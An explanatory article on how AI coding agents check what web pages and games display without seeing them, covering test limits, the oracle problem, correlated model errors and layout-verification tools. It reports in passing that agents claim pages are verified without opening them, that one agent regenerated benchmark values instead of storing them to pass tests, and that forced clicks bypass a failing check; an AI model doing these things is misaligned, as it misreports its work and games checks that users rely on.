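# How AI coding agents verify what software shows and how it plays without perceiving its output

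## What a coding agent observes of the program it writes

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. Programmers use such agents to build web pages, phone apps and games, as well as software with no visual interface. The user of a page or game gets a picture, often a moving one with sound, while the agent by default gets text such as test results, logs and error messages.

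Coding agents commonly change a web page's code, then run the formatter (which tidies the source text), the type checker (which catches mismatched kinds of data) and the tests. When everything passes, the agent reports "Implemented and verified", though nobody has opened the page. Ogbemudia (2026), in *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser*, calls this a routine and lists faults that these checks miss: a control that overlaps its neighbour, a selected item without its highlight, a filter that leaves the old data on the page, map layers in the wrong order, and a dialog that opens but does not fit on the screen. Ogbemudia estimates that a person spots such faults in about three seconds.

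### The loop and what comes back

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands and receives their output. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, often a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and control then returns to the user.

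The model observes only what the harness appends to its context. A type checker returns a list of errors with line numbers, or nothing. A test run returns counts of passes and failures, with a message for each failure. The command that starts a local copy of a website returns an address and a line or two of log output. The command that starts a game may return nothing until the game closes or a time limit runs out, even while the game is drawing frames to a window. The model can therefore receive the same few characters whether the first level works or the window is black.

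In a session that Anthropic uses to explain its agent software, the user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in a login module. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the module and its test file, edits the module, then runs the tests again and gets three passes. It reports that it has fixed the bug, and the loop ends. Text is adequate here because a login function has no appearance. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the same cycle for a like button: Claude reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and returns the work, and the user then checks it by hand. The user also checks the result in Bolin's example, where the agent adds a diagram to a project's front page and the user replies that the diagram lacks the bike shed.

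### From source code to the perceived image

A coding agent might write a web page with a map of shops, a filter for those open now, and a Save button that opens a dialog. The page begins as source files, with HTML for the content, CSS for the styling and JavaScript for the behaviour. Formatters and type checkers work on these files. A unit test runs one function from them and compares the result with an expected value. For example, a test might give the filter forty shops, twelve of them open, and check that it returns those twelve.

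A browser reads the files, runs the scripts and builds the DOM, its tree of page elements. The tree now contains a button labeled "Save" and, after a click, a dialog. A test can search the tree for both, although the browser has not yet computed where anything in it goes on the screen.

In the next step, layout, the browser calculates a rectangle for every element from the tree, the style rules, the window width, the font measurements and the image dimensions. If the style rules make the dialog 900 pixels wide and the user's phone is 390 pixels wide, the overflow first appears at this step. A script running in a real browser can read these rectangles as exact numbers.

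Then the browser paints the rectangles with letters, colours and pictures, some on top of others. If it paints a map's land layer last, that layer covers the shop markers, and the user sees an empty map although every marker is in the DOM with the right coordinates. A screenshot copies the painted pixels, so it is the earliest record in which the markers are missing. Many browser games and some maps use a canvas, an element that scripts draw on freely. The DOM then contains a single canvas node, whatever the scripts draw on it.

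The last two stages are display and perception. A monitor or phone shows the pixels at its own size, brightness and colour setting. A headless browser, which lays out and draws pages without a visible window, does not reach the display stage, and neither do its screenshots. At the perception stage, a user looks at the screen and may or may not find the Save button. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can assess a screenshot, but its input is the drawn image, not a user's experience of it. Each stage can introduce faults, so tests of earlier stages cannot show that the final image is correct.

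A game uses the player's input to update its state (positions, speeds, score and lives, all stored as numbers), then draws a frame from that state. The player sees the frame and responds with the next input. This loop repeats many times a second. A unit test calls a single function and reads the resulting state. Scripted play sends a fixed sequence of inputs and usually reads the state too, though it can also capture frames.

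*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that both write and operate software, gives the example of a platform game in which the character jumps onto a platform and falls through it. The game builds and starts, and a still screenshot may look right, because the fault is in what happens from one moment to the next. In another of its games, collecting one item moves the counter from 0/2 straight to 2/2. A screenshot showing 2/2 looks correct unless the viewer knows that the player has collected only one item.

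### Levels of access

Agents differ in how far along this path they observe. The table orders the levels by how close they are to what the user receives.

| Access | What the agent receives | Faults that first come within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Test output only | Passes, failures, error messages, logs | Wrong return values, crashes, broken rules that have a test |
| Simulated DOM | A page tree built without a browser | Missing elements, wrong text, a click that leaves the tree unchanged |
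| DOM or accessibility tree from a real browser | The page tree, with positions and sizes on request, or a text description of the elements | Overflow, colliding rectangles, controls without a name |
| Still screenshots | The painted pixels at one moment | Wrong colours, bad stacking order, missing pictures, anything on a canvas |
| Interaction with screenshots | Pictures from before and after clicks and key presses | A highlight that never appears, stale data, a key that moves nothing |
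| Video | Many frames in order, with their timing | Flicker, stutter, a fall through a platform |
| Sound | The audio signal | Missing, late or wrong sounds |

A level in this order may lack information that the levels above it provide. For example, a DOM query gives exact coordinates and elements below the edge of the window, which a screenshot does not contain. Wang and colleagues treat queries to the DOM or to the application's state as a separate channel from the screen and exclude them from their visual condition. Their "code-only" agents can read and edit source, run builds, tests and their own scripts, and read the output, but receive no view of the running interface. The benchmark's checking program may read more than either kind of agent. In a board game, the agent might see only the drawn board while the checker inspects the board's data directly.

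Agents often receive a page's accessibility tree instead of a picture of the page. The tree is the browser's text description of the page for assistive software such as screen readers, and it gives each element's role, name and state (for example, a button named "Save" that is enabled). It is compact and easy for a language model to use, but it can list a Save button covered by an advertising banner exactly as it lists an uncovered one.

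Video is a separate level partly because it contains so many images. According to DeepSeek's *Vision*, a guide to image input for the company's Flash model, a request can include at most 600 images. A game that draws sixty frames a second produces that many in ten seconds. The service also shrinks large images to roughly the pixel count of a 1300-by-1300 square. This reduces a screenshot of a 3840-by-2160 monitor to about 45 per cent of its original width and height, and a line one pixel thick ends up thinner than a pixel. A fault that is visible in the agent's screenshot can therefore almost disappear from the image the model receives.

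### Why a simulated DOM has no positions

Many JavaScript projects run their tests in jsdom, a simulated DOM that starts quickly and needs no browser. Its maintainers consider layout out of scope, and according to its package page, jsdom cannot render visual content. The "pretendToBeVisual" option makes the page appear visible to scripts, but jsdom still draws nothing.

Working out where the Save button sits is hard. A program needs to know the width of every letter in the font, where lines break in a window of a given size, the height of the resulting paragraphs, and how the style rules divide the remaining space. When a user complained that jsdom and a browser gave different measurements for the same drawing, a jsdom developer replied that the team would "have to write a whole layout engine" and that nobody had had the time.

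Tessl notes in its documentation of the package that requests for an element's width or rectangle return zero. This is worse than an error message, because a test that checks whether a dialog's right edge lies inside the window compares zero with the window's width and passes for a dialog of any size. Tessl's remedy is to supply the needed values by hand. This lets the code run, but a test of position then reads back a number that the test's author typed in.

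Dodds, a JavaScript teacher, recommends using jsdom more narrowly, to confirm that an element has the right class or style, and trusting the browser to lay it out properly. This is reasonable because browsers seldom miscalculate layouts, but the style rules could still be wrong, and in the cases considered here the agent has just written them.

### No image input, or no image

An agent may lack a view of its program because the model takes no images, or because the harness supplies none.

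Some current coding models accept only text. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) states on its page for *GLM-5.3*, a model built for long programming tasks, that the model "currently supports text-only inputs". The sample request on the same page asks it to design and build a personal blog with a homepage, a list of articles and a page for each article. *KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev*, a smaller coding model with downloadable weights, is also limited to text because the release leaves out the vision components, according to its model card.

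New releases are adding image input. DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash in September with "native visual understanding". Z.ai's *Model Overview* lists image and video input for GLM-5.3-Flash, a sibling of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's successor, GLM-5.4, added vision on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Mistral has hosted GLM-5.4 with image input since 2 December. Text-only models will still stay in use for a while. Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists GLM-5.3's weights as available for download, and anyone who has them can keep running the model.

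Even a model that accepts images can view a program's display only if the harness passes it an image. The shell tool that Bolin describes runs a command and returns its output, which in his example is a string of text. If the command saves a screenshot to disk, the model receives at most confirmation that the file exists. DeepSeek's interface accepts images inside tool results, so a harness can pass the screenshot itself to the model. Ogbemudia does this with a few lines of configuration that connect the agent to Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling browsers.

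The same connection helps a text-only model less. It can click, type and read the page tree or exact coordinates, but to learn about the rendered image it needs a program that computes numbers from the pixels or a vision-language model that describes the screenshot. The coding model doesn't receive any details that the description omits.

Even when an agent has an image-capable model and a browser, someone has to make sure it looks at what the program displays. Willison, in *Agentic manual testing*, includes "look at screenshots" in his prompts as a reminder. Agents have reported to Ogbemudia that they completed browser verification when they had only opened a page and seen it load.

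### What the two claims contain

"The page renders correctly" bundles together several claims, and a check can support one of them without touching the rest.

- Every element the page needs is in the DOM, with the right text. A simulated DOM is enough to test this.
- At each window size the page has to support, the elements fit and do not cover one another by accident. This takes layout, and so a real browser.
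- Colours, fonts, pictures and stacking order leave each element visible and legible. The evidence is in the painted pixels.
- The picture agrees with the program's data, and still agrees after a click, a filter or a reload. Here a check has to operate the page and compare the image with the state.
- The result looks the way the person who asked for it intended. That calls for a reference, such as a design or an earlier approved screenshot, or else for the person.
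- The people who will use the page can find, read and understand what is on it.

"Playable" similarly combines several requirements. The game has to start, which an agent can sometimes confirm from a log. It also has to respond to the player's inputs according to its rules, so that a jump ends on the platform and collecting one item adds one to the counter. The agent can test this by running scripted inputs and checking the game state. Finally, the screen, and the sound where it carries information, must give the player what they need to act. A hidden enemy or an invisible exit makes a game unplayable even when the game state is correct.

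The last requirement is that the goal be reachable, which has a weak and a strong meaning. In the weak sense, some sequence of inputs leads to the end of the game. A program that reads the game's state directly and presses keys with perfect timing can prove this by finding such a sequence. In the strong sense, a person with ordinary reflexes can also reach the end using only the screen and speakers. Neither implies that the person would enjoy the game.

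## Theory: why passing tests do not settle what a user sees

When an agent reports that a page works, it infers what the user sees from the text output of its tests. Let p be the program, here a web page with its scripts and style rules, and let T(p) be the test output. The user sees a picture I(p, e), which also depends on the environment e: the browser, the installed fonts, the window size and the device's colour settings. Tests also run in an environment, but the developer fixes it in advance, so only a change in the program should change their output.

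Suppose the output is t, and the agent wants to conclude C, that the user can see the button for paying. C follows from t only under this condition:

> For every program q and every environment e: if T(q) = t, then C is true of I(q, e).

The inference is invalid if even one program could produce the same test output without a visible button. C may well be true of the agent's own page, but the test output hasn't established it. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the same observations fit more than one state of the world.

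The agent can meet the condition in two ways. It can observe more, so that fewer programs share the same output, or it can justify assumptions about which programs and environments will occur, so that fewer cases remain.

### A Pay button that passes its tests

A checkout page has a button labeled "Pay". The agent's test builds the page in jsdom, finds a button with that name, confirms that it is enabled, sends it a click event and confirms that the payment function ran once. The test passes. It also passes on three faulty versions of the page, which differ from a good one only in their style rules:

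- (a) The button is off screen. The rules place it 900 pixels from the left edge, in a container that does not scroll. A laptop window 1,280 pixels wide shows it and a phone 390 pixels wide does not.
- (b) The button is under another element. A help panel that stays at the bottom of the window lies over it, and the page has no room left to scroll.
- (c) The button is white on white. The rules fix the label at white and let the background follow the device's colour scheme, so the label is legible in dark mode and disappears in light mode.

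The three faulty pages have the same DOM as the good one. The simulated DOM computes no positions, and by default jsdom doesn't load external stylesheets, so the test may never load the faulty lines. Faults (a) and (c) also depend on e, so even someone who knew exactly which program produced the output would need to know a customer's window width and colour scheme to tell whether that customer can pay.

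A real browser helps, but testing tools define "visible" more loosely than a customer would. According to Playwright's guide *Auto-waiting*, an element is visible if its bounding box is not empty and its style is not `visibility: hidden`. All three Pay buttons meet that definition, and so would a fully transparent one. Cypress, a rival tool, counts a transparent element as hidden, according to its guide *Interacting with Elements*, but since version 16 its default visibility check no longer detects elements that are covered, clipped or scrolled out of view.

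A simulated click is a stricter test. Before clicking, Playwright checks which element would receive the click, and if it is the help panel, the click fails after a time limit. Cypress makes a similar check at the button's centre. InfoQ's *The AI Productivity Paradox in Test Automation* warns that a tool may click the covering layer and still report a pass. According to the two tools' guides, this should not happen with an ordinary click, but it can happen with a forced click, which skips the check. Both tools offer forced clicks, and an agent that uses one to get past a failing click turns off the check that detected the panel.

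Even the ordinary click checks only which element receives the click, and the user may not be able to see that element. The help panel can cover the button completely and still let every click through if the style rules make it ignore the mouse. The white-on-white button also accepts clicks normally. InfoQ gives the same example in blue on blue.

| Access | (a) Off screen | (b) Under a panel | (c) White on white |
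|---|---|---|---|
| Output of function tests | No | No | No |
| Simulated DOM | No | No | Only if the test loads the styles and compares the colours |
| Accessibility tree | No | No | No |
| Real browser, "visible" assertion | No | No | No |
| Real browser, ordinary click | Yes, if scrolling cannot reach the button at the tested width | Yes, unless the panel ignores the mouse | No |
| Real browser, positions and computed styles | Yes, at the tested width | Yes, in most cases, by querying which element is on top | Yes for plain colours, harder over a picture |
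| Screenshot | Yes, at the tested width | Yes | Yes, in the tested colour scheme |

The screenshot is the only kind of access that exposes all three faults without a separate check for each. In every case, the picture shows no legible Pay button. A viewer has to know that there should be one, and can't always tell from the picture why it is missing. The agent needs to know the cause to make the repair, and can find it in the positions and computed styles.

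### The oracle problem

Checking a picture still requires a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. The lack of a reliable one is called the oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. One of its examples is a program with more output than anyone can check. A screenshot of a 390-by-844-pixel phone window has 329,160 pixels, and nobody has a list of their correct values.

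*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines a test as a sequence of stimuli and observations, and an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects such sequences. The function may be partial, with no verdict on some sequences. The definitions are broad enough to cover user interfaces, since the stimuli include platform settings and the observations include what appears on an output device.

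The survey measures oracles against an ideal one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Suppose a test of the Pay button records only the contents of the DOM. The good page and the white-on-white page then produce the same sequence, so an oracle that gives a verdict must give the same one for both. If it accepts them, it is unsound, and if it rejects them, it is incomplete. Improving the oracle's judgement can't help, because the test doesn't record the difference between the pages.

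Barr and colleagues sort the research into four kinds, which fare differently on the Pay button:

- A specified oracle compares the result with a written rule, for instance a minimum contrast between label and background. This works if somebody wrote the rule and the test can measure contrast.
- A derived oracle uses some other artefact, often an earlier version of the program. Visual regression tests, which compare a new screenshot with an approved one, belong here. A page that an agent has just built has no approved screenshot.
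- An implicit oracle looks for faults that are wrong in any program, such as a crash. None of the three Pay buttons crashes.
- Where none of these is adequate, a person judges the result.

The survey falls back on people because they may know of expectations and norms that no document contains. Nobody writes down that customers must be able to see the payment button, but anyone who looked at the page would object if it weren't visible.

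### Gaps that better tests leave open

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that testing can fall short. An evaluator, such as a test suite, checks a program against recorded requirements in an assumed environment. The requirement gap is the difference between the recorded requirements and what the people responsible for the software want. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. Both of these lie outside the tests. The third, the evaluation gap, is a fault in the evaluator itself, which accepts a program that breaks a recorded requirement in the assumed environment.

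The main example is a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. An agent asked to make one faster raised its throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test. It noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable and regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not state that a store must keep whatever its clients supply (a requirement gap), and the benchmark used predictable values, which real clients do not send (a model gap).

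The Pay button has a requirement gap if the specification reads "the Pay button starts the payment" but omits that the customer can see the button. It has a model gap if the test suite runs only at 1,280 pixels wide in dark mode. It has an evaluation gap if the specification requires a visible button at 390 pixels and the suite runs at that width but checks only that the button exists.

These gaps have different remedies. More tests or a formal proof can close the evaluation gap, but they can't show that the requirements are right or that customers' phones resemble the test machine. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed, and people can only narrow them with judgement and evidence from actual use. Looking at a page on a phone supplies a little of both judgement and evidence.

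### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Suppose the agent assumes the shop always uses its dark theme. It makes the Pay label white, then writes a test to check that the label is white. The test passes on every device, including those that show the shop in a light theme, where nobody can read the label.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general form of this problem. A builder reads a specification S, interprets it as Ŝ, and derives both the program and the tests from Ŝ. If Ŝ differs from S, the program can pass the tests while both are wrong, and rerunning the tests does not reveal the misreading.

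Existing code can also bias the tests a model writes for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for short Python tasks, then had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests written from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the study discarded easy faults and kept the hardest one for each task.

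The most likely explanation for the gap is that the tests expected the wrong results. The number of tests does not explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when prompted to check its own work and 4,374 from the bare description, but the larger set found fewer faults. Coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run, does not explain it either, since it was about 97 per cent for that model in both cases. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a Java example of a wrong expected result. The faulty code compares a string with an object of another type, which always returns false. A model that read the code took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that requires it.

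These results come from small functions and, in the Python study, mostly small models. Stronger agents may misread less. In Sion and April's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from precise specifications, five times each. Every final program passed the hidden tests, and the shared misreading did not occur. But the builder's tests were incomplete, and when Sion and April put 46 faults into reference versions of the services, those tests detected 85 per cent of them on average. A second copy of the model, which started without the builder's conversation and wrote its first tests before it saw the code, detected 95 per cent. The builder had often implemented a subtle rule correctly without testing it, so a later change could break the rule unnoticed.

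A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, detected 85 per cent, no more than the builder's own tests. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of a different provider from the effect of a model that is worse at this job. Other evidence suggests that changing models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests and their failures are independent, they should share one failure on average. The programs shared far more failures than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30 per cent when one model had written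 all the versions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

A new context or a different model can correct a misreading, but neither lets a verifier see the rendered output. If the second agent also receives only the DOM, it will pass the white-on-white button however carefully it works and whoever trained it. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about additional reviewers, who may examine the program more thoroughly but have no new evidence about either outer gap if they work from the same documents and the same assumed environment.

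### How much a passing suite is worth

Passing tests can still raise the probability that a page is good, though they don't prove it. The size of the increase depends on how often broken pages pass too.

If an agent builds 1,000 pages and 70 per cent of them work for their users, 700 work and 300 are broken. If the test suite passes 95 per cent of the working pages and 60 per cent of the broken ones, then 665 working pages and 180 broken ones pass. (These rates are illustrative; no one has measured them.) The probability that a passing page works is therefore 665/845, or 79 per cent. The tests are worth running, because a page that passes is more likely to work than the 70 per cent average, but about one in five of the pages that the agent reports as verified is broken.

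A failure is more informative than a pass here. 35 working pages and 120 broken ones fail the suite, so a failing page has only a 23 per cent chance of working.

Suppose the agent writes a second suite that reads the same DOM and misses the same faults. It passes the same 845 pages, so the probability that a passing page is not broken stays at 79 per cent. Someone who treated ten such suites as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.60 ten times and arrive at 99.6 per cent, even though 180 of those 845 pages are still broken.

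A check of the screen changes the result because it fails different pages from the suite. If it passes 95 per cent of working pages and 10 per cent of broken ones, independently of the suite, about 632 working and 18 broken pages remain of the 845, and the probability that a remaining page works rises to 97 per cent. Independence matters little at these rates. In the worst case, all 30 broken pages that the screen check would pass are among the 180 that passed the suite, and the probability is still about 95 per cent.

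A page whose only fault is the white-on-white one passes the suite exactly as often as a good page, so a pass doesn't change the odds between them. The gain from 70 to 79 per cent comes entirely from other faults that the suite would have caught, such as a dead button or a wrong total.

Extra checks can also reject good programs. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* distinguishes a miss, where the tester believes a faulty program passed, from a false alarm, where the tester believes a good program failed. In the example, the two checks together reduce the misses from 300 to 18 but raise 68 false alarms. False alarms can be much more frequent in practice. In Sion and April's study, the full set of independent tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, largely because the researchers' own software called some tests without their arguments. After they fixed that,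 the tests still blocked a correct program in 8 runs.

There is some measured evidence that passing tests give partial information about the quality of code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports a manual review of 15 code changes by agents of that time. None was ready to merge. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, and 26 minutes if the change had passed the human-written tests. The sample is small and today's agents are far stronger, but the pattern fits the calculation, since the changes that passed were closer to finished but still needed work.

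### Reasoning from a known renderer

An agent knows more than its test output. It wrote the page, it can reread every line, and browsers follow published rules. The condition at the start covered every program with the same test output, but an agent that knows p and e exactly can in principle calculate I(p, e) without tests.

Krentsel and colleagues allow for such bounded cases. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one correct answer for each. Both outer gaps therefore close for the correctness of its sums, though not for its timing or power consumption. Some questions about pages are similarly bounded. For a given browser and set of fonts, the Pay button's rectangle either lies inside a window 390 pixels wide or it doesn't, and researchers have built tools that prove layout properties of this sort.

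The evidence is then the calculation, which a language model or a browser can carry out. A language model that rereads style rules usually estimates the layout instead of computing it. It may do well on the white-on-white button if both colours are a few lines apart in one file. The button under the panel is harder because its position depends on the height of everything above it. The agent also chose these rules, presumably because it believed they would put the button in the right place. If it misjudged a width while writing, it may well misjudge it again while rereading. A browser is a good choice because it does the same calculation without relying on the agent's earlier judgement.

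### A screenshot is partial too

The argument against test output also applies to screenshots, because a screenshot records only one window size, one state of the program and one moment. There are 1,601 possible window widths from 320 to 1,920 pixels. With two colour schemes, three browsers and a help panel that can be open or closed, that makes 19,212 combinations, and a screenshot shows one of them.

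Most combinations look much alike because a page's layout usually changes at only a few widths. A tester can therefore check a handful, perhaps 390 and 1,280 pixels in both colour schemes. These checks would reveal the off-screen button and the white label, but would miss a fault that appears only between 768 and 800 pixels. A tester who skips those widths is assuming that the program behaves no differently there.

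Behavior over time is harder to sample. InfoQ describes buttons that are "painted but not powered" because the browser draws the page before its scripts have attached anything to them. A click in that interval does nothing, yet the button looks normal in a screenshot. A Pay button that the agent did not connect to the payment function also looks normal in a screenshot, but the jsdom test catches that fault in milliseconds.

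A screenshot and the jsdom test therefore rule out different faults. The screenshot rules out a white label in the colour scheme it was taken in, and the jsdom test rules out a button with no payment function behind it. An agent that uses both excludes more faulty pages than it could with either alone. Experiments that give some agents the screen and withhold it from others can measure how much this helps in practice.

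## Tool studies: computing whether a page looks right

An agent that cannot view a screenshot can still run a program that measures the rendered page and prints the result. Blind web developers also need ways to check pages they cannot see. *DesignChecker* (2024) reports interviews with nine blind or low-vision developers whose screen-reader add-ons missed many design faults. These developers asked sighted people to review their pages, but found the comments hard to understand and act on. A measurement such as "the label ends 14 pixels outside the window" is easy to act on, but a program measures only what someone has programmed it to measure.

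### Geometry assertions

A script in a real browser can request the rectangle of any element and do arithmetic on it. Two rectangles A and B overlap if both of these numbers are positive:

> width = min(A.right, B.right) − max(A.left, B.left)
>
> height = min(A.bottom, B.bottom) − max(A.top, B.top)

Suppose a phone window is 390 by 844 pixels and a help panel fills its bottom 120 pixels, from 724 to 844. A button runs from 20 to 120 horizontally and from 760 to 800 vertically. The panel and button overlap in an area 120 − 20 = 100 pixels wide and 800 − 760 = 40 pixels high, which is the whole button.

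Other assertions are just as short. An element is off screen if its right edge exceeds the window width and the page cannot scroll sideways. A box clips its content if the content is wider than the box and the style rules hide the excess, so a 260-pixel label in a 200-pixel box loses 60 pixels. To find which element would receive a click at a given point, the script looks up the topmost element there. It should try several points, because a button with its left third under a banner still passes a check at its centre.

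Each assertion covers particular elements at one window size and in one state of the page. Its result also depends on the test machine's fonts, and a wider font on the user's device can push the same label out of its box. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark that includes page repair, lists occlusion, overflow and blocked clicks among its defects, and a script can detect all three. It also lists crowding, which a script can detect only once someone has decided how many pixels of space are too few.

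The test's author also has to decide which overlaps to allow, since a badge overlaps its icon on purpose and an open menu covers part of the page. A test that forbids every overlap will reject good pages. The author can instead list the pairs of elements that must not overlap, but the test will then miss any pair the author didn't think of.

A general rule replaces the list of pairs for one family of faults, those in right-to-left layouts. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so a page in either language should be laid out as the mirror image of an English one. Yadav (2026), in *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects*, renders the same component in both directions in a headless browser and measures each block's distance from the side where the text starts. If a menu is 16 pixels from the left edge of its container in the left-to-right version, it must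 be 16 pixels from the right edge in the right-to-left version, within a tolerance of 2 pixels. A second check searches only the right-to-left version for signs of a fault, such as a border on just the left of Arabic text.

Yadav rebuilt 14 real faults from the repair histories of Bootstrap and Material Components Web, two libraries of ready-made page components. The checks found 13 of them and reported no faults in the repaired versions. Comparing the two directions found 11 of the 13. Yadav treats these results as an upper bound because each fault was tested alone on a minimal page. The checks found one of the two faults tried with Bootstrap's actual historical style sheet.

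### Checking a page against itself at many widths

*Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages Without an Explicit Oracle* (Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2017) uses a different rule to separate intended overlaps from faults. Two elements that overlap at every window width were probably designed to, while an overlap that appears only in narrow windows is probably a fault.

Their tool, ReDeCheck, opens a page in Firefox at widths from 320 to 1,400 pixels in steps of 60, and also at every width where the style rules switch layout. When the arrangement differs between two neighbouring widths, the tool keeps halving the interval until it finds the pixel where the change occurs. It records which elements contain, adjoin or overlap each other over each range of widths, then searches the record for five patterns:

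- **Collision:** two elements overlap, but are apart at the next wider width.
- **Protrusion:** an element sticks out of a container that held it at the next wider width.
- **Viewport protrusion:** a visible element extends beyond the page itself.
- **Small-range layout:** an arrangement lasts for only a few pixels of width.
- **Wrapping:** an item drops out of its row onto a line below.

Faults that appear only in a small range of window widths often come from a mistake at the boundary between two sets of layout rules. If one set covers windows up to 768 pixels wide and another covers windows from 768 pixels, both apply at exactly 768. On one live site, the top menu covered the company's logo at a single width.

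ReDeCheck found 33 distinct failures on 16 of 26 live pages. One of the researchers inspected the pages by eye at the preset widths of five popular testing tools and saw 22 to 27 of the 33, depending on the tool. ReDeCheck took about three minutes or less on all but one page.

The tool also raised 48 false alarms, and another 83 of its reports concerned overlaps or protrusions that nobody could see, for example because only transparent margins had met. Walsh and colleagues calculate that a developer has to look at a page about four times for each real failure. An agent without vision cannot do this checking, but a second program can do part of it. *Automatic Visual Verification of Layout Failures in Responsively Designed Web Pages* (Althomali, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2019) describes Viser, which changes the opacity of the reported elements and compares the pixels in the area where the failure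 was reported. If the pixels stay the same, the overlap has no visible effect. On 117 ReDeCheck reports, Viser agreed with an earlier human classification 87.2 per cent of the time, usually in under a second per report. Seven of the 15 disagreements concerned differences that a person could hardly see, in two cases only two pixels.

Walsh and colleagues did not measure how many failures ReDeCheck misses, so the number is unknown, but some misses follow from its method. The tool treats an overlap that appears at every width as intended, so it does not report a panel that always covers a button. It also stores no colours, so it cannot detect a white label on a white background.

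Width-dependent faults matter for pages that models write. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) classifies 88.3 per cent of the compatibility failures in such pages as page-level, mostly layouts that do not adapt to the window. *HTMLCure* (2026) ran pages written by the model Kimi-K2.5 through an automatic browser check and found only about 15 per cent usable without changes. The causes included broken responsive layouts, dead controls and missing content.

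### Proving a layout for every window in a range

ReDeCheck samples widths, so it can miss a fault that appears only between two sampled widths. In *Verifying That Web Pages Have Accessible Layout* (2018), Panchekha, Geller and colleagues prove claims about a page's layout for every window size in a chosen range. Their program, VizAssert, translates the page, the browser's layout rules and the claim into a set of linear equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for a window size and default font size that would make the claim false.

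For example, a button that starts 900 pixels from the left of the window and is 100 pixels wide has its right edge at 1,000 pixels. To check the claim that this edge lies inside the window, VizAssert would search the allowed window widths for one smaller than 1,000. If the widths range from 390 to 1,920, the solver can return 390 as a counterexample, and the developer can open the page in a browser at that width. If they range from 1,024 to 1,920, no counterexample exists and the claim is proved. On a real page, the position of each box depends on many others, but the search has the same form.

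The proof applies to a model of a browser, which the team built from CSS 2.1, a version of the official styling standard. They tested the model on 1,006 of the standard's conformance tests for line height, margins and floating elements. It passed 915, and the other 91 relied on features the model leaves out.

The team wrote 14 claims in a formal language. Eight were general, such as "text does not overlap" and "interactive controls are on screen", and they checked these on 62 professionally designed pages. The other six each concerned a single page. That makes 502 combinations, with these results:

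| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Proved for the whole range | 414 |
| Real violation found | 64 |
| False alarm | 13 |
| No answer within 30 minutes | 11 |

One violation was a sidebar whose section titles were smaller than the links below them. One false alarm came from the word "SALE", whose text box overlapped a date. The box leaves room for the tails of letters such as "p", but capitals have no tails, so the word and the date did not overlap on the screen.

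The range covered widths of 1,024 to 1,920 pixels, heights of 800 to 1,080 pixels, and default font sizes of 16 to 32 pixels. That is more than four million whole-number combinations, but it includes no phone screen sizes. As the example shows, a button that no phone user can reach may still have a valid proof for that range. The tool's user chooses the range and can avoid this problem by including phone sizes.

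Other limits are harder to remove. VizAssert ignores JavaScript. A tester could save a page after its scripts have run and verify the copy, but the proof would hold only for that state. Of the 100 pages the team first downloaded, 38 used styling outside VizAssert's model. Flexbox and grid, which many new pages use for layout, are not part of CSS 2.1. Panchekha's *Automated Reasoning for Web Page Layout* reports that large pages are also a problem and introduces a successor, Troika, which verifies a page's components separately.

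### Contrast

Geometry cannot detect a white label on a white background, but a short calculation can. It comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes, as UW PLSE's *Finding and fixing accessibility issues with axe* (2024) explains. The screen mixes each colour from red, green and blue, with values from 0 to 255. The calculation divides each value by 255 to get s, then converts s to a quantity of light, c:

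> c = s / 12.92 if s is at most 0.04045; otherwise c = ((s + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The luminance L weights the three results by how bright each colour looks to the eye, and the contrast compares the lighter luminance with the darker:

> L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue
>
> contrast = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) / (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

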